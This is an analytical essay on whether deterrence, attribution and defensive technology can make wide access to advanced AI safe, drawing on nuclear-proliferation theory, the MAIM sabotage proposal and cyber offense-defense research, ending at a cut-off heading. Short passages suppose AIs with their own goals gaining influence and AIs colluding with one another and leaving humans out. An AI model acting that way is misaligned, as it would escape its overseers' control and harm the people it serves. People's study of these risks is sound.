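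Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win with bearable losses, which is hard to predict. According to Waltz, nuclear weapons make the prediction easy, because a leader only needs to know that attacking might mean losing several cities, not who would win. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and Waltz asked what government would risk losing so many people at once. Leaders only have to be "sensitive to costs", even if they aren't wise or especially rational. Idi Amin, for example, slaughtered Ugandans but stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed that Britain might really send troops.

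Waltz thought a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack because the attacker would have to destroy all of it. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but wouldn't promise 100%. A poor country could deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies, and uncertainty about which were real would make everyone more careful.

*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf 2002) identifies three requirements for stable deterrence that both optimists and pessimists about nuclear proliferation accept. First, other countries must not attack a country while it is building its weapons. Second, each country must have weapons that would survive a first strike, so that it doesn't have to fire on a mere warning. Third, people must not set off weapons by accident or without permission. Waltz expected new nuclear states to meet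 all three because they would have every incentive to.

Scott Sagan, the best-known critic of this view, replied that armies don't reliably act in their country's interest. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book he wrote with Waltz, draws on the study of large organizations, which follow routines, protect their budgets and hide their mistakes. Sagan looked mainly at the United States because its armed forces were professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems there would probably be worse elsewhere.

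Senior American officers repeatedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned his fellow chiefs of staff that the country had to be ready for decisions that might involve general war. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, and in June 1954 he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" Sagan worries about countries where officers don't answer to a leader who would overrule them.

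Forces that looked safe from attack were often vulnerable. The Soviet Navy ran an undersea cable to a base for missile submarines, sent many messages over it unencrypted, and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near it. An American submarine found and tapped the cable, and the US Navy could then trail the Soviet submarines. In June 1967, Egypt's dawn air patrols routinely landed at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45 and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force while its crews were at breakfast.

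Accidents are the most alarming part of nuclear deterrence. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their nuclear missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and somebody later altered the evidence to keep superiors from finding out. On October 28, 1962, the North American air defence command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack, and the confusion cleared up only when no explosion occurred in Tampa. American commands made few changes afterwards and repeated many of the same risky practices in a nuclear alert in 1973.

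Nobody has fought a nuclear war, which supports Waltz, but a run of lucky escapes would have looked the same. Knopf concludes that the record can't settle the debate unless several nuclear wars occur. He also points out that a theory can predict better than its rival and still be a worse guide to policy. If Waltz's predictions are right almost every time and the exceptions are nuclear wars, a government could accept his theory and still try to stop the weapons from spreading. Likewise, someone could expect deterrence to restrain AI's users most of the time and still want to limit access to advanced AI.

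### What the formal models assume

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, modeled the optimistic case. They assumed that a conflict between two countries may become nuclear if only one has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. In their model, the chance that a conflict between two countries becomes nuclear therefore rises at first as more countries acquire nuclear weapons, then falls, and reaches zero when every country has them.

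Counting pairs of countries shows why. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If one country has nuclear weapons, nine pairs have one armed and one unarmed country. If five countries are armed, there are 25 such pairs, and if all ten are, there are none. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker accepted that proliferation has dangers but thought that inequality in nuclear power might be more dangerous. They advised arming only countries that had no nuclear weapons and faced an enemy that did.

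In the model, spreading a dangerous capability until everybody is safe carries the most risk halfway through. Everybody ends up safe only if the risk between any two armed countries is practically zero. If all of the roughly 190 countries had nuclear weapons, there would be 17,955 armed pairs, and a yearly risk of one in a million for each pair would add up to about 1.8% a year.

Intriligator and Brito (1981) argued in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* that a new nuclear state is both another country that might start a nuclear war and another that might punish whoever does. Total risk falls only if the threat of punishment deters states enough to outweigh the added risk. With seven nuclear states, adding an eighth reduces the yearly risk of someone starting a war only if each state becomes more than 12.5% less likely to start one. If the number rose from seven to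 eighteen, the most Waltz considered, each state would have to become more than 61% less likely to do so.

Fifteen years later, the same two economists doubted that anyone could supply those numbers. Brito and Intriligator (1996) wrote in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* that a model has to predict both the direction and the size of the change in each country's chance of starting a war, and that most models in economics and political science can't. They recommended treating the whole formal debate with caution. They also thought that accidents and other unintended behaviour would probably matter most. That favours Sagan, since more arsenals mean more chances for an accident, and fear of retaliation does little to prevent one.

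### From a few states to millions of people

Suppose that Waltz was right about states. The result still wouldn't carry over to a million people with dangerous AI, for several reasons.

One difference is that a country's ruler has usually sought the job, and as Waltz put it, rulers "want to have a country that they can continue to rule". People who download a model aren't selected this way, so millions of them are much more likely than a few dozen governments to include some of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it.

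The number of relationships also grows much faster than the number of actors. A million people make about 500 billion pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of producing a catastrophic attack, there would be an attack about every two years on average. Most of those people will never hear of each other, so counting every pair overstates the danger from quarrels, but strangers also can't deter each other. A government can study a handful of rivals and tell each of them what it won't tolerate, but nobody can do that for a million people, most of whom have given no sign that they need watching.

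Waltz himself would not have welcomed a world of many equal powers. He believed that two great powers keep the peace better than several, because each knows whom to watch and neither can leave a problem to others. With three or more, he thought, it is less clear who is responsible for what, and miscalculation is more likely. He was relaxed about new nuclear states partly because he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to keep dominating them. OpenAI's founders wanted nearly the opposite, with power spread so evenly that nobody dominates. Like Waltz, Cimbala (2017) sees danger in a larger number of rivals, and warns in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that a world of several regional nuclear rivals could be much harder to manage than the Cold War was.

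The speed at which weapons spread also matters. Nuclear weapons spread to seven countries over 35 years, which gave each country time to learn caution, and Waltz opposed spreading them quickly. He also assumed that the world would survive if a weak country used its few warheads. A small group that released a sufficiently contagious virus might do far more damage than that, and might leave few people able to punish the group.

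### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

The most developed proposal for deterrence in AI involves only states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

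1. A state begins a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Its rivals expect to be in danger whatever happens. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone's survival is at risk. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else.
3. The rivals therefore won't wait. They spy on the project and prepare to disable it, beginning with covert sabotage, moving up to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and in the last resort bombing them.
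4. Each state can foresee this, so none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can build as many bombs as it likes but faces retaliation if it uses them. Under MAIM, rivals threaten a country to stop it from building the AI system at all, and they would carry out the threat by wrecking the project rather than punishing the population. This is closer to a preventive strike, which Waltz and Sagan both treat as a breakdown of deterrence.

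Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes have a mixed record at best. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. By Waltz's account, nobody carried out such a strike until Israel bombed an Iraqi facility in June 1981, and that raid made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. Great powers have mostly sat still while a rival gained a decisive weapon, so it isn't obvious that they would act differently over AI. The best argument that they would is probably that a state risks much less by hacking a data centre than by starting a war with China, and that superintelligence might be a bigger prize than an atomic bomb.

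Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't suggest that ordinary people could deter each other either. They propose deterrence between governments, which have a lot to lose, and nonproliferation to keep advanced AI from "rogue actors" such as the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, protect model weights from theft, and make developers build in safeguards against misuse.

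The two parts depend on each other. Sabotage can stop a project only while the dangerous capability is confined to a few large data centres. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, sabotaging those data centres no longer removes the capability.

Critics of MAIM have mostly concentrated on three difficulties. One is seeing what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear test, but a better training method gives off no comparable signal. Waltz liked uncertainty about how many warheads would survive an attack because it makes a nuclear attacker hesitate. Uncertainty about how close a rival is to superintelligence might instead make a nervous government strike too early, or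 a complacent one wait too long.

Another difficulty is deciding how much AI progress should trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with an earlier idea, an international agreement that its members would enforce with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Both depend on there being some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. If governments set the threshold low, they will be threatening to bomb ordinary commercial research, but with a high threshold they may have only weeks to act, or may learn too late that they had no time at all.

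The third is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but warns that it risks turning into a military conflict. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Governments therefore face a trade-off, because the security that protects weights from theft also removes the mildest options for sabotage. The same paper doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. A few years' delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to make AI safer.

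Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue that mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project with or without a doctrine, so the choice is whether to make that situation more stable. The original paper had suggested stating in advance which actions would bring which response, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections.

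This is a decent reply on escalation, because it's hard to see how a secret threshold would be safer than a public one. It's weaker on observability, because inspections help only if the states accept them. Two governments that trusted each other enough to allow thorough inspections could perhaps agree to stop racing without any threats. MAIM seems most useful as a description of a danger that governments should prepare for, and it gives little reason for confidence.

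### Deterrence among individuals

Some people extend the argument to individuals. George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, has argued that the main danger is a few organizations controlling AI, and that power should be spread so widely that no one can impose their will on the rest. In a 2023 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, Hotz expected AIs with different goals to compete with each other rather than unite against humanity. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent AIs would find ways to bargain with each other and avoid damaging fights, and that humans would be left out. If he is right, a balance among many AIs could be stable without protecting their owners.

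Deterrence also faces a simpler problem, even if every AI obeys its owner. An armed householder can deter a burglar because the burglar is in the house and the householder can shoot without hurting anyone else. To punish whoever engineered a pandemic, a victim would first have to identify the culprit, who might be on another continent, and then have a way to hurt them. An AI that could do this for every private citizen would itself be a dangerous weapon.

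When more groups can retaliate, it is more likely that one of them will retaliate against the wrong target. Suppose a hundred groups want revenge for an attack, and each has a 1% chance of blaming the wrong culprit. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one group goes after somebody innocent. It takes only one mistaken group, just as in the unilateralist's curse it takes only one overoptimistic experimenter to go ahead with a dangerous experiment. Courts exist partly so that victims don't decide for themselves whom to punish.

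Hotz's argument applies better to a would-be tyrant than to a terrorist. A government that wants to dominate its population can be located, wants to survive, and needs many people to cooperate. Wide access to AI might well make that domination harder. This supports wide access as a check on concentrated power, but it offers little help with the one person in ten million who wants everyone dead.

### Who did it?

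All of these threats depend on finding the attacker. Waltz thought that no country would dare to set off a nuclear weapon anonymously, because it "could not be sure of remaining unidentified". That is convincing for a government with cities to lose, since even a small chance of being identified (a) is enough to deter it when the loss from retaliation (L) is enormous. A person with less to lose might accept the same odds.

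AI will probably make some attackers harder to identify. Investigators often trace a cyberattack through the attackers' habits, such as the tools they reuse, the hours they work, and the mistakes they make in a foreign language. Attackers can use AI to write new code and fluent text in any language, and to imitate another group's style so that suspicion falls on that group.

Wide access also lengthens the list of suspects, which could matter even more. When only five organizations in the world can carry out an attack, the attack itself is a strong clue to who did it. If all suspects are equally likely at first, and the evidence then fits one of them a hundred times better than it fits any other, the chance that this one is guilty is 96% with five suspects but only 9% with a thousand. Evidence that would justify retaliation in a world with few capable actors would therefore be far too weak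 to justify it in a world with many.

Poor attribution lets guilty people escape and can also get innocent ones punished. A threat discourages an attack only if attacking raises the chance of punishment, so *a* in the formula should be the size of that increase. Waltz thought that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be careful even in its rhetoric, because the victim of an anonymous attack might blame Libya and use the opportunity to strike it. But a country that expects to be blamed whatever it does has less reason to hold back, and a third party that wants a war between two others has an incentive to forge evidence.

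AI also helps investigators. It can search more network records than any human team could read, spot that two attacks share an unusual technique, or compare an engineered virus with the published work of thousands of laboratories. A single trace left at any step may be enough to identify an attacker. If AI spread dangerous skills, many of the newcomers would be careless amateurs, who might be fairly easy to catch.

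Hosted access helps investigators too, because the developer may have an account name and a payment record. Attackers can use stolen accounts, but a log of their requests could still reveal a plan before they carry it out. The developer has none of these records if attackers download the weights and run the model themselves.

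## Can many well-meaning users stop the few who attack?

Defences such as patched software and vaccines work without anyone having to identify or deter attackers. The hope is that many well-meaning people with powerful AI will find weaknesses and build protections before the few who attack can do much harm.

### Outnumbering the attackers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 letter defending the company's open-weight models that when AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review). The reasoning is mostly about computing power. If everyone has roughly the same model, a bank that can run a million copies should beat a criminal who can run a hundred, because the bank's copies can search its systems day and night and fix most weaknesses before the criminal's copies find them.

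This version needs defenders to be much bigger than attackers, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's more recent writing. In an August 2026 essay, he called for "broadly distributed" superintelligence and warned that if rival labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" (Fortune, 2026). But large institutions can keep dangerous individuals in check only if they are more powerful than individuals. Perhaps their advantage could be big enough for defence and too small for domination, but releasing a model's weights wouldn't produce such an advantage.

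Attackers can also concentrate their resources. If a defender has a thousand times the attacker's computing power but ten thousand systems to protect, it has only a tenth as much for each system as the attacker can aim at one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly argues that as the most capable models become more expensive to run, well-resourced attackers may benefit because they can spend heavily on a few high-value targets.

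### Copying the attackers' strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) discusses a more abstract version of this idea, which concerns AIs with goals of their own rather than human attackers. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If hostile AIs held 1% of the world's resources and people with trustworthy AIs held the other 99%, those people should end up with about 99% of the influence, because they could also do whatever the hostile AIs did to grow, such as investing or inventing things.

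Christiano presented this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and the replies to the post give reasons it might be false. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. People may also be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano also worried that some people will hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

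With catastrophes, a more basic problem is that copying the attacker's strategy doesn't work against someone who only wants to destroy. Releasing a second virus, for example, wouldn't stop an epidemic. Copying works when each side is competing for a larger share of something, such as money or followers. Against a destructive attacker, defenders need a different strategy, which may take far more resources or not exist at all.

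### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't assume that defence will keep up, and argues for deliberately speeding up the technologies that protect people. He made this argument in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025) develops the idea in *d/acc*, which is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means advancing defensive technologies faster than dangerous ones.

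The essay illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. People can update their pocket air testers to detect the virus within a day of scientists sequencing it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

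Partial cooperation could be enough to stop an outbreak. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect four others, and that filtered air cuts this to two. If 60% of people then take precautions that fully protect them, each case infects only 0.8 others on average. The outbreak shrinks without anyone having to find the attacker, even though 40% of people took no precautions.

Buterin argues that spreading power without building defences is unstable, because when attacking is easy, either a catastrophe eventually happens or somebody offers to protect everyone and stays in charge permanently. He also distrusts centralised protection, partly because safety rules usually exempt militaries, which he thinks are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

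The objection he found most compelling is that air filters and secure software might take decades to spread, while superintelligence might be about six years away. He accepts some central control in reply. He would begin with legal liability for harm, and if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a weekly approval. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't use it to favour a friendly country or company.

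Defensive acceleration is the most convincing of these proposals because it treats strong defence as something people have to work for. It gives only qualified support to wide access. It clearly favours giving everyone air testers and secure software, but a general-purpose model with public weights helps attackers as soon as it helps defenders.

### Why a majority isn't enough

If well-meaning people control 99% of the world's AI, they can stop every attack only if stopping one takes no more than 99 times as much AI as launching it. In practice their advantage will be smaller, because most of them will be using their AI for other things, such as writing reports and planning holidays. If they devote 1% of it to defence and attackers devote all of theirs to attack, the two sides will be using about the same amount.

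Stopping 99% of ransomware attacks on hospitals would be an excellent result. The same rate would be far too low against viruses that could each kill millions because, as Bostrom argued, only one group has to succeed.

Defenders also have to act on what they learn. According to *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (Song, 2025), AI models can find previously unknown software flaws for "a few dollars", yet hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes. More AI may not shorten that delay much if a hospital can't switch off the affected machine or has no budget for the work. Large technology firms can spend heavily on the latest defences, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organizations, which rely on human defenders against attackers equipped with AI. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that small utilities, school systems and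 local governments need public support and tools that have already been tested before they can use AI for defence. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give negligent owners a reason to act, although a small water utility may still be unable to afford better security.

### What happens as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance between offence and defence can shift as both sides invest more, even if their investments grow equally. People often treat this balance as a fixed ratio, as if an attacker always needed three dollars to beat a defender's one.

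Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a border. If both armies are small, the defender has to leave gaps and the attacker can send everything through one of them, but if both are very large, the defender can hold the whole line. The Maginot Line was France's fortifications facing Germany. France didn't extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done much better if both countries had had twice the resources.

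The same reasoning applies to zero-days, which are software flaws that the people responsible for the software don't know about. Suppose that a system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender puts in enough to find D and fixes each one. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero-days left for the attacker is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

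The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender misses. ("Min" means the smaller of two numbers, since neither side can find more flaws than exist.) With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Fraction the defender misses | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
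| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further effort helps the defender because it leaves fewer flaws that only the attacker knows about. A new AI tool that multiplies everyone's effort can therefore make a poorly defended system less safe and a well-defended one safer.

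Wide access also changes the number of attackers, and the model has only one. When there are many, fixing most of the flaws protects much less than it seems to. Suppose ten attackers each find one of the ten flaws at random. If the defender has fixed five, there's a 99.9% chance that at least one attacker has a flaw that still works. With nine fixed, the chance is still 65%, and with a hundred attackers it's close to certain. The chance falls to zero only when all ten flaws are fixed.

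The model's other simplifications could favour either side. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they'll probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. This is an argument for making sure defenders have AI tools as good as the attackers'. But in the model, the defender repairs every discovered flaw and nobody adds new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Andrew Lohn's prediction that AI will probably produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", so N may keep growing while defenders search.

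AI may already help some large software firms more than it helps their attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that after a group of American firms got early access to a powerful Anthropic model, the share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But most attackers couldn't use the model, so this is evidence for giving defenders access first and reveals little about giving everyone access at once.

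More investment doesn't always help defenders in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every point of attack, and on attacks failing at fully covered points. They doubt that a warship can achieve this against missiles, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. If both sides fire equal numbers and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its missile, then on average one missile out of ten gets past, or a hundred out of a thousand, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

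Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. A contagious virus is worse than a missile in that a single infection can lead to millions more, but it's easier to deal with in that an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. As in Buterin's story, the protection doesn't have to be complete, but it does have to be in place early and in most of the population, and releasing a model's weights doesn't put physical protections such as air filters in place.

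### When publishing helps defenders more

Defenders often learn about a weakness from the same publication as attackers. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, critics argued, borrowing from computer security, that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile.

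Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when such arguments are sound. Publication helps attackers more if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge otherwise and if they can understand and apply it. It therefore most helps those who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Working code or a trained model also helps less skilled people far more than a general description does.

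For defenders, the same two considerations apply, along with three more:

- how many additional people will start working on a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists, or the weakness is built into the system;
- how easily the solution can reach everyone who needs it.

Researchers often say that a publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse to publish.

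Software flaws meet nearly all these criteria. Attackers have a good chance of finding them independently. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it around the world. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor at once. But organizations that don't install updates remain exposed. Mosk cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Publication can therefore make a hospital that takes 471 days to install the fix less safe, even though it makes most other users safer.

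Vaccines, unlike software patches, have to be manufactured and delivered to people one at a time, while the virus spreads by itself. For some viruses, such as HIV, scientists still have no vaccine. In cases like that, publishing how to make a dangerous virus helps attackers but gives defenders little to work with. Air filters and masks avoid part of this problem because they work on many different pathogens and people can put them in place before anyone knows which one is coming.

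Physical infrastructure is slow to change for different reasons. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and there was no simple, complete fix short of replacing the whole lock system. Oil facilities and airports are similarly hard to protect from drones, which can arrive from almost any direction and hit many points. An attack on one building or pipeline doesn't spread to the next, which limits the harm. Power grids and water systems are more worrying because the same software flaw can exist at many sites, and operators may not be able to shut down equipment for repairs.

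Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. This is plausible as a general rule, but much of the defensive work models now do is finding flaws in software, where the conditions that favour openness partly apply. The same model might therefore help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity but do the opposite in biology, and a developer who publishes the weights can't release only the capabilities that help with software.

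### What experts expect

Most recent expert judgements are about cybersecurity, where experts mostly expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, surveyed AI and security researchers and practitioners, who expected AI to keep favouring attackers, though by a narrowing margin. Guo and colleagues also reviewed the evidence and found that AI had influenced attack more than defence. Criminals were already using it on a large scale to deceive people, for instance through phishing and fake voices, but most AI attacks on software were still confined to research. Guo and colleagues thought coordinated effort could eventually shift the advantage to defenders, and recommended giving defenders access first.

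The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026, after the most capable models had become much better at finding flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 57% said that AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also said AI would "very likely" improve every kind of cyber defence the survey listed. Both can be true, because AI can help with every kind of defence and still help attackers more. The institute concluded that the main obstacle was deploying defences at scale rather than the technology itself.

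The US National Academies reached a similar view in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation with experts. AI could help overstretched security teams find flaws and respond to attacks faster. But in the near term, the National Academies expect it to favour attackers by reducing the time, expertise and effort an attack requires. They see better security practices across society as the remedy.

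CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had on balance helped defenders so far, but warned that this might not last. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents in live contests where each team attacks the others while protecting its own machines. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. This result counts against the idea that attackers always win, but contest teams, unlike many hospitals, can repair their machines immediately.

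The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats the question as unsettled. It notes that tools built for defence can also help attackers, and cites one study that found attackers have the advantage in biosecurity. The report came out in February, before that year's largest improvements in AI hacking.

The experts may also mean different things by "favouring" one side. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how difficult they are. It argues that the useful question is how AI shifts the balance, since the aim is to push it towards defence wherever it is now. The surveys don't settle who should have access, because someone who expects AI to help attackers for the next few years could reasonably want either to restrict it or to get it to every hospital as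 fast as possible so that each can defend itself.

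## How does the spread of AI differ from the spread of nuclear, biological and conventional weapons?

Anyone who wants to restrict AI needs a way to enforce the restriction. Governments have tried to limit the spread of many dangerous technologies, with very uneven results. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test, while almost any militia with some money can get assault rifles. Much of this difference is due to how hard it is to obtain each additional weapon.

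The last column of this table describes only models with open weights, because hosted ones are far easier to control.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Small arms and drones | Cyber tools | AI models with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | High: each bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium | Low: microbes multiply | Tens to thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
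| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Skill, and samples of some pathogens | Hardly any | Skill, and flaws that nobody has patched | None for copying, advanced chips for training |
| Time to acquire | Years, often more than a decade | Months to years | Hours to weeks | Minutes to copy, months to develop | Hours to download, months to train |
| Visibility to inspectors | High | Low: the work looks like medical research | Low | Very low | Fairly high during training, almost none afterwards |
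| Civilian use | Partly separate: ordinary reactor fuel can't make a bomb | Vaccine research uses the same methods | Hunting, farming, filming | Security testing | The same model serves both purposes |
| Can anyone reverse the spread? | Sometimes: South Africa dismantled its bombs | Partly: states can destroy stocks but not knowledge | Slowly and incompletely | Partly: patches make some tools useless | No |

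### Copies, inputs and inspectors

A country that has built one atomic bomb needs several more kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium to build another, whereas copying an AI model takes only a little electricity. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Microbes are also easy to copy, but the people growing them have to keep them alive and avoid getting infected.

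Running a model is harder than storing it, because the largest open-weight models need a rack of data-centre chips. Most people who want to run one have to rent a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year or less. A capability therefore tends to reach people who can afford servers first, and people with a gaming computer some months later.

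Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that training AI depends on a scarce physical input, advanced chips, just as building a nuclear bomb depends on enriched uranium or plutonium. But every bomb contains its own fissile material, whereas the chips that trained one model can train another, and people can copy the finished weights without those chips.

Inspectors can also detect nuclear programmes more easily than biological ones. Reactors, centrifuges and fuel are hard to move across a border unnoticed, and few enough countries have them that intelligence agencies can watch them all. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection agency. The Soviet Union joined that treaty in the 1970s and went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme. AI falls between the two. A data centre big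 enough to train a leading model uses enough power to be noticed, but nobody can detect a copy of the trained model on a private server.

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear weapons are much easier to keep from spreading because there is a clear line between civilian and military nuclear programmes. Nearly 50 countries have arrangements with the United States under which they run nuclear fuel through reactors but agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The line is less clear than this suggests, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it enough for a bomb, but inspectors can measure how far the enrichment has gone. They have nothing comparable to measure in an AI model, because the same system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

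Countries have sometimes reversed the spread of a weapon. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then took them apart. After doctors eradicated smallpox, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two approved sites. Some hacking tools stop working once programmers patch the flaws these tools exploit. But once a model's weights have been released, nobody can find every copy, and each copy remains as capable as it was on the day of release, though better defences may make it less dangerous over time.

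### How a capability gets out

AI spreads fastest through open release. One developer can give the whole world a capability, and other countries' governments may learn of it when everyone else does.

Independent development takes longer, but secrecy does little to stop it. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by private firms in 2023 and two built by governments. Many firms are therefore working towards the same abilities, and when one succeeds, the others learn that the goal is achievable. No government can hold back a capability just by controlling its own laboratories, as the nuclear powers could for a while.

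In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on textbook-style questions that GPT-3.5 had generated, and they matched or beat models about twice their size. The developer still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from, but it needs only hosted access to the stronger model, so keeping that model's weights secret doesn't prevent distillation. The stronger model's developer can cut off accounts that collect answers in bulk, although these may be hard to tell apart from ordinary heavy users.

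Theft can transfer all of a model's capabilities at once, and how far they spread depends on the thief. An intelligence agency that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, which adds one state to the actors with those capabilities. Someone who posts the file online makes it available to everyone. A thief might instead steal a training method, which is useful only to someone with the chips to apply it.

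Falling costs eventually make all of these routes more accessible. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) collects several estimates of how fast this happens. One is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves every 8.4 months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 13 months. Another, a CNAS projection, is that the cost of training a model to any given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years, or by half every six months. At that rate, by 2029 a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much to train as a family car costs to buy. Kembery warns that progress could reach a limit before then.

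### Two effects of cheaper training

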